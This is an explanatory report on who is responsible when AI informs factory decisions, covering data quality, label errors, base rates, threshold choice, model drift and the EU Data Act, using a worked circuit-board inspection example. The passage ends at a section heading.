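# Who is responsible when AI informs manufacturing decisions

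## What does AI decide in a factory, and who else shapes the decision?

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to inspect parts, predict breakdowns, suggest machine settings, plan production and draft documents. They have used early forms of AI for more than 40 years, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a review of factories in the European Union. The range of tasks has since grown. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists quality control, inspection, maintenance and scheduling as work that once relied heavily on people and that algorithms can now handle.

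In many plants, a person still has the formal say over the AI's output. When that output is wrong, it is often unclear who is responsible, because the person who approved it may have had only a few seconds to review it and several companies built the system that produced it.

Most of the AI that runs close to the machines is machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, which generate text, are newer to factories, where they are mostly used for office work.

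### From the sensor to the decision

In an oven that melts solder onto circuit boards, for example, a sensor measures the temperature. A controller, a small rugged computer beside the machine, repeatedly compares the reading with a set value and turns the heater up or down, with no person involved. The reading also appears on a supervisory screen, where an operator (the person who runs, watches or inspects at the machine) can see it next to the alarms. From there it goes into the historian, the database where the plant stores its sensor readings over time.

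A model can use data from the historian to estimate, for example, how likely the heater is to fail within a week. Its output then goes either to a person, as a message or a proposed repair order, or back to the controller, as a new set value.

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Engineers commonly sort a plant's systems into layers using the Purdue model. The layers below, with examples of established and possible AI uses, come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government bodies.

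| Level | What sits there | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Nothing itself; the devices supply data for models |
| 1 | Controllers | Spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state, using small pre-trained models |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and screens for one line or cell | Detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Predict maintenance needs; recommend actions to operators |
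| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improve workflows; analyse plant and office data together |

The level roughly indicates how much time people have to catch a mistake. An error in a controller can reach the machine almost at once, while an error in a planning tool on the business network usually passes through several people first. But an integrator can connect a site-wide model directly to the controllers below it, which can leave less time than the model's level suggests.

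### The kinds of decision

The most familiar case is accepting or rejecting a part. A camera photographs weld seams, castings or circuit boards, and a model trained on labelled pictures marks any that look defective. If the model is wrong, the plant scraps or reworks a good part, or sends a bad one to the customer.

The decision to stop a machine for maintenance depends on a forecast. Some models detect unusual readings, and others estimate how soon a component will fail. These decisions are hard to evaluate afterwards because a technician who replaces a gearbox early seldom learns whether it would have broken.

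AI can also change a setting, such as the injection pressure in plastic moulding or the temperature of a weld. Some of these models learn by trial and error, and their errors waste material on a real machine. The OECD lists the cost of failed experiments and resistance from operators among the obstacles.

Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines and sends vehicles around the site. A poor schedule mostly causes delays. But some systems plan production and repairs together, and postponing a repair to finish an order means taking a risk of breakdown on somebody's behalf.

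Releasing a batch means deciding that a finished batch may leave the plant. In drug manufacturing, the rules give this decision to the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects procedures, materials and batches. AI can help prepare the records that the department reads.

A few systems are also part of a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure could injure someone. One example is a camera system that detects a person near heavy machinery and shuts the machine down before anyone has time to approve the decision.

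### Informing, recommending, acting

AI that informs reports a condition, such as a motor vibrating unusually, and a technician works out what to do. AI that recommends proposes a specific step, such as replacing the bearing on Saturday or lowering the oven temperature by five degrees.

*Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026) describes generative AI tools for process plants that answer operators' questions and recommend how to handle a situation. Tan and Hoffmann, researchers at the automation company ABB, also note that an operator could misuse such a tool by asking how to run the process in an unsafe state that looks more profitable. The tool might answer from its general knowledge of similar plants, outside the site's standard procedures. In that case, the operator has shaped the advice as much as the model has.

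Some AI systems act unless someone stops them. For example, a system might announce a new oven temperature and apply it after two minutes if nobody objects. An operator who is busy at another machine has then in effect agreed to the change. By contrast, when there is a human in the loop, a person must approve the output before it takes effect.

Some AI acts without waiting for a person to approve or object. One example is a controller that uses a built-in model to balance loads. Software agents, which can choose and start actions themselves, could be another, although the examples CISA and its partners give are of agents on business networks, not in the machinery.

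How much a model decides depends mostly on what the plant connects it to. The same image model can show a score on a screen, print "reject" beside the picture, or open a gate that drops the part into a bin. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a person's chance to correct it varies greatly.

### How common it is

In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 7% in 2021, according to OECD reporting of a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Much of this AI handled language, and text mining was the most common technology, at 4.6%. Only 2.8% of manufacturers used AI for production processes, and 2.7% used image recognition, the technique behind visual inspection. About a quarter of pharmaceutical and electronics firms used some form of AI, compared with 7% of food processing firms.

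Other surveys report much higher figures. *Industrie 4.0* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 42% of German industrial companies used AI in production. Bitkom's *Industrielle KI am Standort Deutschland skalieren* (2026) gave 20% a year later, but as a share of AI users, so the lower figure does not indicate a decline. In China, the Xinhua report *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) cites a national research centre's figure of 34.2% for AI in key manufacturing uses in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 points from a year earlier.

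Part of the spread comes from the wording of the question. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, compared two rounds of the US Census Bureau's business survey. In September 2025, when the question was about using AI to produce goods or services, 10% of firms in all sectors reported using it. In November, when the question was about using AI in any business function, 17.3% did. AI use also varies with firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the national rate was 19.8%, but 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

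*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in the same survey that manufacturing lagged the knowledge industries in AI use, and that production was among the functions where AI-using firms were least likely to apply it. Only about one business in ten responded, so small differences in the data deserve little weight. Even allowing for growth in AI use since 2024, a typical small European factory probably has no AI on its production line, while a large electronics plant may well have some.

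AI that acts alone looks rarer still. Among US firms that use AI, 66% told the Census Bureau that they use it only to assist with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. In Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) found that 20% of small and mid-sized firms in all sectors used AI, but only 1% used it to move machines autonomously.

The European survey also found that fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers had developed AI in-house in 2024, while about 6% used off-the-shelf commercial products. This matters for responsibility because most factories that rely on a model are using one that somebody else built.

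### A circuit-board line and the people around it

Suppose a factory line makes 10,000 circuit boards a day, and 1% of them are defective (the base rate). A camera photographs every board, and a model scores each image and flags boards that may be defective. It flags 93% of the defective boards (its detection rate) and 1.7% of the good ones (its false alarm rate). An inspector examines the flagged boards and decides whether each one is defective. The other boards move on to the next station.

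The inspector, who counts as an operator here, is the last person in the chain and controls the least. An inspector can clear or condemn a board and perhaps stop the line, but cannot retrain the model and never sees a faulty board that the model has let through. When the model gives bad advice, the inspector can only override it, meaning act against that advice, or ignore the tool altogether. Tan and Hoffmann expect plant operators and maintenance technicians to switch software off the first time it gives false output that they cannot explain.

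Other plant employees affect which boards reach the inspector. The process engineer sets the oven temperature and often the score above which the model flags a board. Lowering that score catches more defects but also sends more good boards to the inspector. Maintenance staff clean the lens and replace the lamps, and a dim lamp can alter every image. Quality staff define what counts as a defect, and they may also label the pictures from which the model learns. If they disagree about borderline solder joints, the model will learn from inconsistent labels.

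Companies outside the plant also shape the decision. The machine builder, which makes the production equipment and places it on the market, has set where the camera sits and how fast boards pass beneath it. The AI supplier, which builds or sells the model or the software around it, chose the training method and may be the only party able to retrain the model. The integrator joins machines, controls and software into a working line, and its engineers decide easily overlooked details, such as whether a board passes or waits when the model returns no score. One company can have several of these roles. Tan and Hoffmann note that firms providing industrial AI often also provide the devices and networks it runs on.

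The plant owner, the company that runs the factory and uses the AI there, has the broadest influence. It chooses the system, signs the contracts, and decides how many inspectors work a shift, how many seconds each has to check a board, and whether workers are thanked or reprimanded for stopping the line. It can also take the model out of service. It usually cannot examine the inner workings of a product it has bought and repair them.

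### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a faulty board gets through and a customer's equipment fails. People who ask who was responsible may be asking any of four things.

People who ask who is responsible may want to know who or what caused the outcome. The cause could be a dimmed lamp, a flagging threshold set too high, or a tired inspector, and quite possibly all three. A model can be responsible in this sense, just as a worn bearing can.

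People who ask who was responsible may mean whose task it was. The inspector's task was to judge flagged boards, and a maintenance technician's was to check the lamps. Someone can perform a task properly and still be part of the cause, as when an inspector correctly clears every good board that was flagged while the bad one passes without a flag.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept the consequences. The head of quality may have to tell the customer what happened and what will change, despite never having handled the board or worked on the model. That explanation requires records and some understanding of how the model behaves, and the AI supplier may have both.

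Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A company can be liable even if its staff made no identifiable mistake, and a contract or insurance policy can shift the cost to another party.

Everyday statements about AI at work tend to confuse different kinds of responsibility. In *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, an opinion piece, the consultant Holmes (2026) argues that AI should gather information and that a qualified person should interpret it and "remain responsible for consequential choices". This is a fairly clear division of tasks, but it is harder to defend if the same person must also answer for a threshold that the process engineer chose, or pay for a defect that the model never flagged.

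## How do faults in production data become bad recommendations, and who answers for the data?

A model depends on its training examples and the readings it receives each day. Lee and colleagues count data quality among the most critical challenges for AI in manufacturing, because industrial data are often noisy, incomplete or inconsistent in format. Many of the records also predate the model. A plant logs temperatures to run an oven and repairs to close a job, and an AI project later uses both for a purpose nobody had planned for.

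### Sensors that lose calibration

A sensor loses calibration when its output stops matching the quantity it measures. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), a study of sensor networks, separates two causes. Something else in the surroundings, such as humidity, can affect the reading, or the sensor itself can change and respond differently to the same conditions. Changes in the sensor are unpredictable and can spoil the data well before the next maintenance visit.

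Suppose the temperature sensor in the solder oven begins to read five degrees too low. The controller turns up the heater until the reading matches the set value, so the oven is five degrees too hot. The data historian stores normal temperatures. Solder defects increase, and a model that searches the records for a cause finds nothing wrong with the heat. It might recommend a slower conveyor, which would leave the boards in the oven longer and make things worse. A process engineer who checks that advice against the historian will see the same normal temperatures.

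Ordinary tests of a model can miss this. Developers often use cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with different parts. The training and test data then usually come from the same period and contain the same sensor errors. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) found that standard cross-validation overestimates how well models perform when sensors change. Sensor faults are one cause of drift, the loss of model accuracy as the process or its data change.

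Data errors can spread further when a plant estimates a quantity instead of measuring it. Process plants often cannot measure concentration or yield continuously, so they use a soft sensor, a model that estimates the value from other readings. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), these estimates can become biased after a sensor loses calibration, the raw material changes or technicians service the equipment. Correcting the model with new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. In the meantime, the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

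### What the historian throws away

Engineers designed data historians when storage was expensive, and many plants still use settings that discard readings. *Statistical evaluation data exception and compression algorithm applied industrial data* describes how one filter in the PI System, a historian product, drops values that have barely changed and another compresses what remains.

The compression method, called swinging door, keeps one reading and drops the ones after it for as long as a straight line passes within a set distance of them all. An engineer chooses that distance. When someone later requests the missing values, the historian calculates them from the line. A tank that fills steadily for eight hours may leave only two stored points, according to Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real*.

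Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, measured how compression distorts process data. They took three uncompressed records of liquid flow, each nearly three hours long with a sample every ten seconds, and compressed them to different degrees. The reconstructed records varied less than the originals, and their averages had shifted slightly. Engineers look for leaks by searching for small shifts in the average, so they could mistake the effect of compression for a leak. A plant that sets its alarm limits from a compressed record may also set them too tight, because the process appears steadier than it is.

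Once compressed to less than a third of their original size, two of the three records also showed a false non-linear pattern. Engineers use such patterns to diagnose faulty hardware. In another industrial data set that Thornhill and colleagues examined, the data historian had compressed one signal almost 94-fold, and nobody could recover the original readings.

Control Global describes a team investigating a sudden reversal of flow at a large compressor. The engineers saw flows and temperatures rise or fall steadily in the seconds before the event and tried to work out which had moved first. After some hours, someone asked how often the data historian took a sample. It sampled every ten seconds, and the slopes were only lines it had drawn between stored points. A model trained on the same interpolated data could not have checked the sampling interval and would have treated the slopes as early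 warnings.

Gaps in the data cause similar trouble. If a network fault cuts off a sensor for ten minutes, the software may draw a line across the gap, leave it blank or repeat the last value. If it repeats the last value, the process looks very stable even though the sensor is sending no data.

### Clocks that disagree

To learn which oven conditions cause defects, a model has to match each board with the temperature it experienced. If a line makes 10,000 boards a day, running around the clock, a board passes every 8.6 seconds. If the camera's clock is 43 seconds ahead of the oven's, each board is matched with the temperature record of a board five places away. The model then links a brief dip in temperature to boards that were not in the oven at the time, and the real cause of the defects looks harmless.

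The time stamp may come from the control system, the server that passes the data on, or the historian. Control Global notes that engineers can sometimes choose the source, but that people at the plant may not know which one is in use.

Sensors also report at different rates, so someone has to align their readings in time. *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* (2020) describes a product that records each sensor's most recent value under the current time, unless the customer suggests another method. This is fast and simple, but a reading that is a minute old can appear beside one taken just now. The paper recommends that the supplier and the customer check the processed data together often, since the supplier's engineers may not understand the process and the customer may not know what data the model needs.

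### Maintenance logs and missing failures

Technicians write maintenance logs to order parts, account for their hours and close the job. The date in a log may be when someone finished the paperwork, days after the fault appeared. An entry such as "pump replaced, OK" does not show whether the pump had failed, was about to fail or was due for replacement. A model that predicts breakdowns needs that distinction. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) quotes a practitioner whose data "was not created for how we use it".

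Good maintenance also removes the examples that a model would learn from. Suppose a plant replaces each of its 200 bearings after six months unless it fails first, and only four fail early. The plant knows only that the other 196 lasted six months. If a developer counts every replacement as a failure, 98% of the recorded "failures" are planned replacements, and the model learns to recommend the existing schedule. If the developer counts the planned replacements as healthy bearings, the model has only four examples of failure to learn from. Statistical methods for incomplete lifetimes can use the 196 records properly, but only if the log shows which replacements were planned and which followed a breakdown.

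Tan and Hoffmann warn that data from machines of the same type cannot simply be analysed together, because engineers adapt each machine to its purpose. This makes it harder for a plant to use failure data from similar machines elsewhere. They add that companies overhaul plants every few years without updating the engineering data, so the documents may describe a machine that has since changed.

Some failures are missing from the data because they destroy the equipment that records them. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe car crashes wreck the recording hardware, so a team with data on 10,000 crashes could lack the most important tenth. A fire or explosion in a plant could also destroy nearby sensors.

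### How far inspectors agree

The labels on the training images depend partly on who applied them. According to an article in Quality Digest, inspectors, shifts, suppliers and factories may disagree about what is acceptable and where a defect begins. The night shift might reject slightly dull solder joints that the day shift accepts.

Plants measure this with an agreement study. Several inspectors judge the same parts at least twice, in a different order each time and without seeing earlier answers. Quality staff then compare each inspector's answers with their own earlier ones, their colleagues', and reference answers from experts or a laboratory test.

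The percentage of matching answers can mislead when defects are rare, because two inspectors who pass almost everything will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed share of matching answers and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two inspectors each catch 85% of defective boards and wrongly reject 2% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 1% of boards are defective, the inspectors give the same answer on 95.9% of boards. They would agree on 94.5% by chance alone, so kappa is only about 0.25. Managers who relied on the 95.9% figure would think the inspectors agreed very well.

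Even one person's labels can change over time. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a project outside manufacturing that graded visibility in images. When the reference labeller graded 232 images again three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed. The median kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.31. But of the images given a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed in the same broad category, good or poor. Plants may therefore get more dependable labels from a few broad categories than from a fine scale of severity, although this might not hold for images of solder joints.

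Agreement between inspectors also doesn't prove accuracy, since both can make the same mistake. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See tested accuracy directly by having 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones, a scrap rate that See considers untypical of visual inspection. Using the inspectors' confidence ratings to choose which parts to recheck was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

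### Seventy per cent of the defect labels are wrong

Suppose the plant asks inspectors to label a full day's production as training data. They catch 85% of the defects, as in See's experiment, but wrongly reject only 2% of the good boards, compared with the 35% See found.

| True state of the board | Labelled "defect" | Labelled "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Defective (100 boards) | 85 | 15 |
| Good (9,900 boards) | 198 | 9,702 |

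The inspectors apply 283 "defect" labels, and 198 of them (70%) are wrong. Only about 2% of all labels are incorrect, but good boards outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on good boards produces more false defects than there are real ones. A model trained on these labels would mostly learn what wrongly rejected boards look like.

This result depends on the base rate. If the plant put together a set of 100 defective and 100 good boards, the same inspectors would produce 85 true "defect" labels and two false ones. Having a different inspector check all 283 rejected boards also helps. If that inspector's errors were independent of the first one's, about 72 true and four false labels would remain, but 13 more real defects would be missed. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the same odd reflection is likely to fool both people.

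Some evidence suggests that models can tolerate bad labels. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), adding 5% random label errors to a defect detector's training data lowered its average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large data set, but inspectors' errors are often not random. People repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of borderline joint, and a model can learn those mistakes as if they were a rule. An overall error rate such as 5% also reveals little about how many of the rare "defect" labels are correct.

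### Defects that never reach the training data

Once the model is running, the inspector no longer examines every board, only the roughly 261 that the model flags. These are 93 of the 100 defective boards and about 168 of the 9,900 good ones. If the inspector judges them as accurately as before, 79 of the defective boards get a "defect" label and 14 pass as good. The seven defective boards that the model missed also count as good, because nobody examined them.

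With the new labels, the share of "defect" labels that are false has dropped from 70% to 4%, or about three good boards. But 21 defective boards are now in the archive as good, and seven of these have a kind of defect that the model already misses. If the plant retrains the model on this archive, it adds about 210 boards with that kind of defect a month as examples of good work. The model may then classify such boards as good with even higher confidence.

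The plant will not find the problem in its own records, which show a detection rate of 100% because the inspector confirmed only defects that the model had flagged.

To find the missed defects, somebody has to examine boards that the model has passed. If an inspector checks 200 of them a day at random, the sample will contain about one missed defect a week, and the inspector has an 85% chance of recognising it. A plant manager could easily mistake this checking for wasted work. Electrical tests later on the line and customer returns can reveal more, if someone traces each fault back to the right image and corrects the label.

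Some teams use a model to check the labels. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that one team ran its trained model over all the data and reworked the examples where the model's output differed most from the label. This finds wrong labels on a scale that people could not manage. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so it can miss defects that the labellers missed.

### Who owns the chain of data

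By this point, the maintenance department, quality staff, process engineer, integrator and AI supplier may all have altered the data, and each may have done its own task properly. To study how practitioners experience this, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 people from nine organisations between April and June 2026, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They grouped passages from the transcripts into themes using reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the analysis.

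The practitioners trusted data less when they could not tell who was responsible for its quality, how others had changed it, how it had influenced the model or whether they were allowed to use it. Teams owned individual sources, models or checks, but often nobody owned the links between them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

Nine of the 16 participants worked on automotive and safety-critical AI and only one in industrial automation. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and one of them did the coding, with no measure of agreement between coders. They describe the links they found between ownership and trust as interpretive, not causal. Still, the account fits the circuit-board line well. Maintenance is responsible for the oven sensor, quality for the labels and the AI supplier for filling gaps in the data, but none of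 them would normally investigate whether a miscalibrated sensor had distorted a recommendation.

A plant owner can close part of this gap by naming one person who can trace a recommendation back through the model to the readings and labels, and who has the authority to stop bad data from being used. That person would not have to repair every fault. The contract with the AI supplier would also have to give the plant access to the supplier's part of the record.

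### When someone falsifies the data

Deliberate falsification is easier to attribute than a careless setting. At the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which made steel castings for US Navy submarines, the director of metallurgy spent years changing failed strength and toughness results into passes for more than 240 batches of steel. A laboratory employee discovered altered test records in 2017. According to the US Department of Justice, the company told the Navy about discrepancies but misleadingly suggested that fraud was not the cause.

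The authorities held both the company that sold the castings and the metallurgist who changed the data accountable. Bradken, the company, agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million to settle the civil case. The metallurgist pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2022 a federal court imposed a prison sentence of two and a half years and a $50,000 fine.

The case did not involve AI, but a model trained on those records would have learned that weak steel passes the test. Its developers could have compared the predictions with the recorded results and found close agreement. To discover the fraud, they would have needed the original test records or new tests of the steel.

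### Who controls the machine's data

The plant owner normally controls the historian, the maintenance log and the inspectors' labels. The machine builder may control data that the machine sends to the builder's servers. The AI supplier may hold the cleaned training set and the rules for filling gaps, even if the readings came from the plant.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, sets rules for data from connected products, including industrial machinery. It has applied since 12 September 2025. The "user" of a machine is the company that owns, rents or leases it, usually the plant owner. The "data holder" is whoever controls access to the data, according to the European Commission's non-binding guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026). This is often the machine builder, but it can be a component maker whose part transmits readings over its own SIM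 card. If the data stay on the machine or go only to the plant's computers, there is no data holder.

An AI supplier can also become a data holder if it provides a "related service", meaning software that exchanges data with the machine in both directions and affects how it works. A tool that sends new temperatures to the oven could qualify, but one that only analyses readings generally would not.

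The act requires builders to design machines so that users can access the data easily and free of charge, and directly where relevant and technically feasible. If users have no direct access, the data holder must supply readily available data on request, along with the information needed to interpret it. The plant owner can also have the data sent to another company, such as an AI supplier. For the circuit-board line, the rules apply roughly as follows.

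| Data | Can the plant owner demand them from the data holder? |
|---|---|
| Oven temperatures with their time stamps | Yes, if readily available |
| Inspection images that software uses to judge boards | Probably; the Commission's guidance treats images from cameras used as sensors as covered |
| Defect scores from the builder's proprietary model | Generally no, unless the contract provides for it |
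| Readings from before 12 September 2025 | No, according to the Commission's guidance |

The cut-off date makes the act less useful for predicting breakdowns, because a plant that needs ten years of data on rare failures cannot use the act to demand the builder's older records.

The act also requires a data holder, such as a machine builder, to have a contract with the plant owner before it trains its own model on the plant's non-personal data. The plant owner may not use the data to develop a competing machine. The data holder can withhold trade secrets if it and the plant owner cannot agree on how to protect them, and in exceptional cases it can refuse outright if disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It must justify either decision in writing and notify the authorities, and the plant owner can challenge the decision.

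These rules may change. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up the amendments that the Commission published in November 2025 as part of a wider package. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed their position on the package in October 2026, ahead of negotiations with the European Parliament.

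The Data Act requires the data holder to supply data "of the same quality as is available to the data holder". JD Supra's *European Commission clarifies key concepts of the Data Act in updated FAQs* explains this as the quality the holder would provide to another company in its own group. So a builder may not keep the detailed readings and give the plant a compressed copy. But the act does not require the data to be correct, or the holder to invest substantially in cleaning them. If the oven sensor reads five degrees too low, the builder can meet the quality rule by handing over the same wrong temperatures it uses itself.

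## How do models go wrong in production, and what can the plant see of it?

Even a model trained on accurate data will miss some defects and flag some good parts. Of the roughly 261 boards the model flags each day on the circuit-board line, only 93 (36%) are defective.

It is easy to assume that a model with a 93% detection rate is right 93% of the time when it flags a board. But the detection rate describes only defective boards, and this line makes 99 good boards for every defective one. Even a low false alarm rate then produces many false alarms. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same model gives very different results at different base rates:

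| Base rate | Defective boards a day | Flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,083 | 86% |
| 5% | 500 | 627 | 74% |
| 1% | 100 | 261 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 179 | 5% |

If the plant improves its soldering, the flags become less reliable even though the model has not changed. At a base rate of 0.1%, the inspector examines about 18 good boards for each defective one among those flagged. CISA and its partners advise plants to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

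A model's alarms can look more reliable in a test than they will be on the line if defects are more common in the test. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) tested an alarm for cheese production on 50 processes, 24 of which were defective. The alarm detected 17 of the defective processes and went off wrongly four times, so about 81% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of processes were defective, about 4% of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

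Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is an even poorer guide. The circuit-board model is 98.3% accurate, but a model that passed every board would be 99% accurate. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) shows the same effect in real circuit-board data, where a dummy model that never reported a defect was 99.2% accurate and beat four of the five trained models.

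### Setting the threshold

The best threshold for flagging a board depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a board is defective, C_reject the cost of rejecting a good board, and C_miss the cost of passing a defective one. Rejecting the board has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_reject, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Rejecting is cheaper when

*p* > C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss).

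If a wrongly rejected board costs €5 and a missed defect costs €500, the threshold for rejecting a board is a 5/505, or about 1%, chance that it is defective. The plant should therefore reject even a board that is 98% likely to be good. With 100 such boards, rejecting them all costs about €490 for the 98 good ones, while passing them all costs about €1,000 for the two defective ones.

The threshold varies widely with the costs. If an electrical test later on the line catches most missed defects, a miss might cost €50 on average, and the threshold rises to 9%. If the boards go into brake controllers and a miss costs €50,000, it falls to 0.01%. If flagged boards go to an inspector instead of the scrap bin, C_reject is only the cost of an unnecessary check, which favors an even lower threshold as long as the inspectors have time to check every flagged board.

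Whoever sets this threshold makes part of every later decision. The inspector can correct a false alarm but never receives the boards that the threshold let through. The threshold can also be set by accident. If an integrator leaves the software at a default of 50%, the plant is treating scrapping a good board as exactly as costly as sending a defective one to a customer. A process engineer who sets the threshold deliberately may still count only the costs in the plant's accounts, where scrap is easier to find than a customer's losses.

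### Probabilities that don't match the line

The formula works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model gives each of 1,000 boards a 1% chance of being defective, about ten should be defective.

Suppose the AI supplier trained the model on equal numbers of good and defective boards, a common way to cope with rare defects. Its scores reflect a base rate of 50%. On a line where 1% of boards are defective, a score of 50% corresponds to a true defect probability of about 1%. An engineer who applied the 1% threshold directly to these scores would flag boards with a true probability as low as 0.01%, and the inspector would have to check far too many good boards. The correction is simple arithmetic, but the engineer needs to know the mix of boards in the training data, and the AI supplier may be the only one who does.

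A single best estimate can also hide how uncertain a model is. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1,200 batches of a chemical that Merck made over five years. Its model predicted each batch's quality from the raw materials, but the model's best estimates identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the control limits, the range in which the plant expects a stable process to stay.

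The researchers then applied conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on known cases to put a range around each new prediction. They chose ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they treated a batch as suspect if its range crossed a control limit, they caught about 80% of the bad batches. That is a large gain, but false alarms must rise too, because a range crosses a limit more often than a single value does. The ranges contained the true value at least 90% of the time overall, but less often near the control limits, where someone has to decide whether to use the materials.

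### Why a good model gets worse

A model that is accurate and well calibrated when the plant installs it can be wrong a few months later. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a new board colour gives the camera pictures unlike those in the training data. In other cases the inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed, which engineers call concept drift. For example, if a new solder alloy leaves good joints looking dull, a model that learned to treat dullness as a sign of a defect will reject them.

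Ordinary production causes both. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) lists new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns as changes in what counts as normal. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) adds product revisions that alter a part's shape, texture or coating. One of Merck's suppliers moved production of a raw material to another site. Material from the new site was supposed to be equivalent, but its measurements formed a clearly separate group. Gao and colleagues also found slower changes, which they attribute to worn equipment, the weather and ageing materials. Lee and colleagues note that models trained on one machine or line often perform poorly on others, so a plant that copies a model to another line can have the problem from the first day.

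Pfab and Rothering of Siemens measured how much accuracy a model can lose. In many electronics plants, an automatic camera system flags suspicious solder joints, and a person checks them and finds that most are fine. The researchers trained models to clear these false alarms before they reached the person. Their targets were to clear at least 40% of the false alarms and wrongly clear at most 1% of the real defects.

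The researchers trained and tested the models on ten random splits of the older half of the data. Two types of model met both targets on average. The researchers then ran these models on the newer half in time order, to simulate use in the plant. One missed 5% to 9% of the real defects, and the other missed 10% to 15%. Both exceeded the 1% limit in the first period after training.

The models still cleared between 40% and 78% of the false alarms on the newer data. A plant manager would have seen the promised saving in labour, while the extra defects passed unflagged to the next station. These results come from replaying old data from one inspection task, so the size of the loss may differ at other plants. The cause probably applies there too, because a random split puts boards from the same weeks into both the training and the test data.

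### What control charts can reveal

Plants have long used control charts to monitor their processes, and the same method works for models. An engineer records a quantity while everything is running well, calculates its average and standard deviation, and usually draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average. A value outside the limits is unlikely to be due to chance, so somebody investigates.

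A chart of the model's inputs gives the earliest warning. If a lamp dims, the average brightness of the images falls within minutes, before anyone knows whether the model has made a mistake. But some changes in the inputs are harmless, and concept drift may not change the inputs.

The plant could chart the model's outputs by tracking how many boards it flags each day. The circuit-board model flags 261 boards on an average day, and if only chance is at work, the count should stay between about 214 and 309. If the false alarm rate rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, the model flags about 340 boards, and the chart shows the problem the same day. But if the detection rate falls from 93% to 60%, the model flags about 228 boards, which is within the limits, so the chart doesn't show that 33 more defective boards a day are getting through.

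Weekly totals would show that the model was flagging fewer boards, but not why. The model would also flag about 228 boards a day if better soldering had cut the number of defective boards from 100 to 65, so a manager could easily mistake a failing model for an improving process.

Confirmed results can settle the question. With the daily random check of 200 passed boards described earlier, an inspector would find about five missed defects a week instead of one. Most other confirmation comes later, from electrical tests at the end of the line or from customers months afterwards. Charts of prediction errors therefore tend to detect drift late, especially when it is gradual, according to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026). Pfab and Rothering point out that their models save money because people stop checking the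 boards, but those checks showed whether the models were right.

Control limits also assume a stable process. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) tested a drift detector on a form of metal 3D printing in which the nozzle rises continuously as the part grows. The detector once signalled drift when the researchers had introduced no disturbance, because the rising nozzle had taken the process outside the range of the model's recent training data.

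### Who can repair a drifting model

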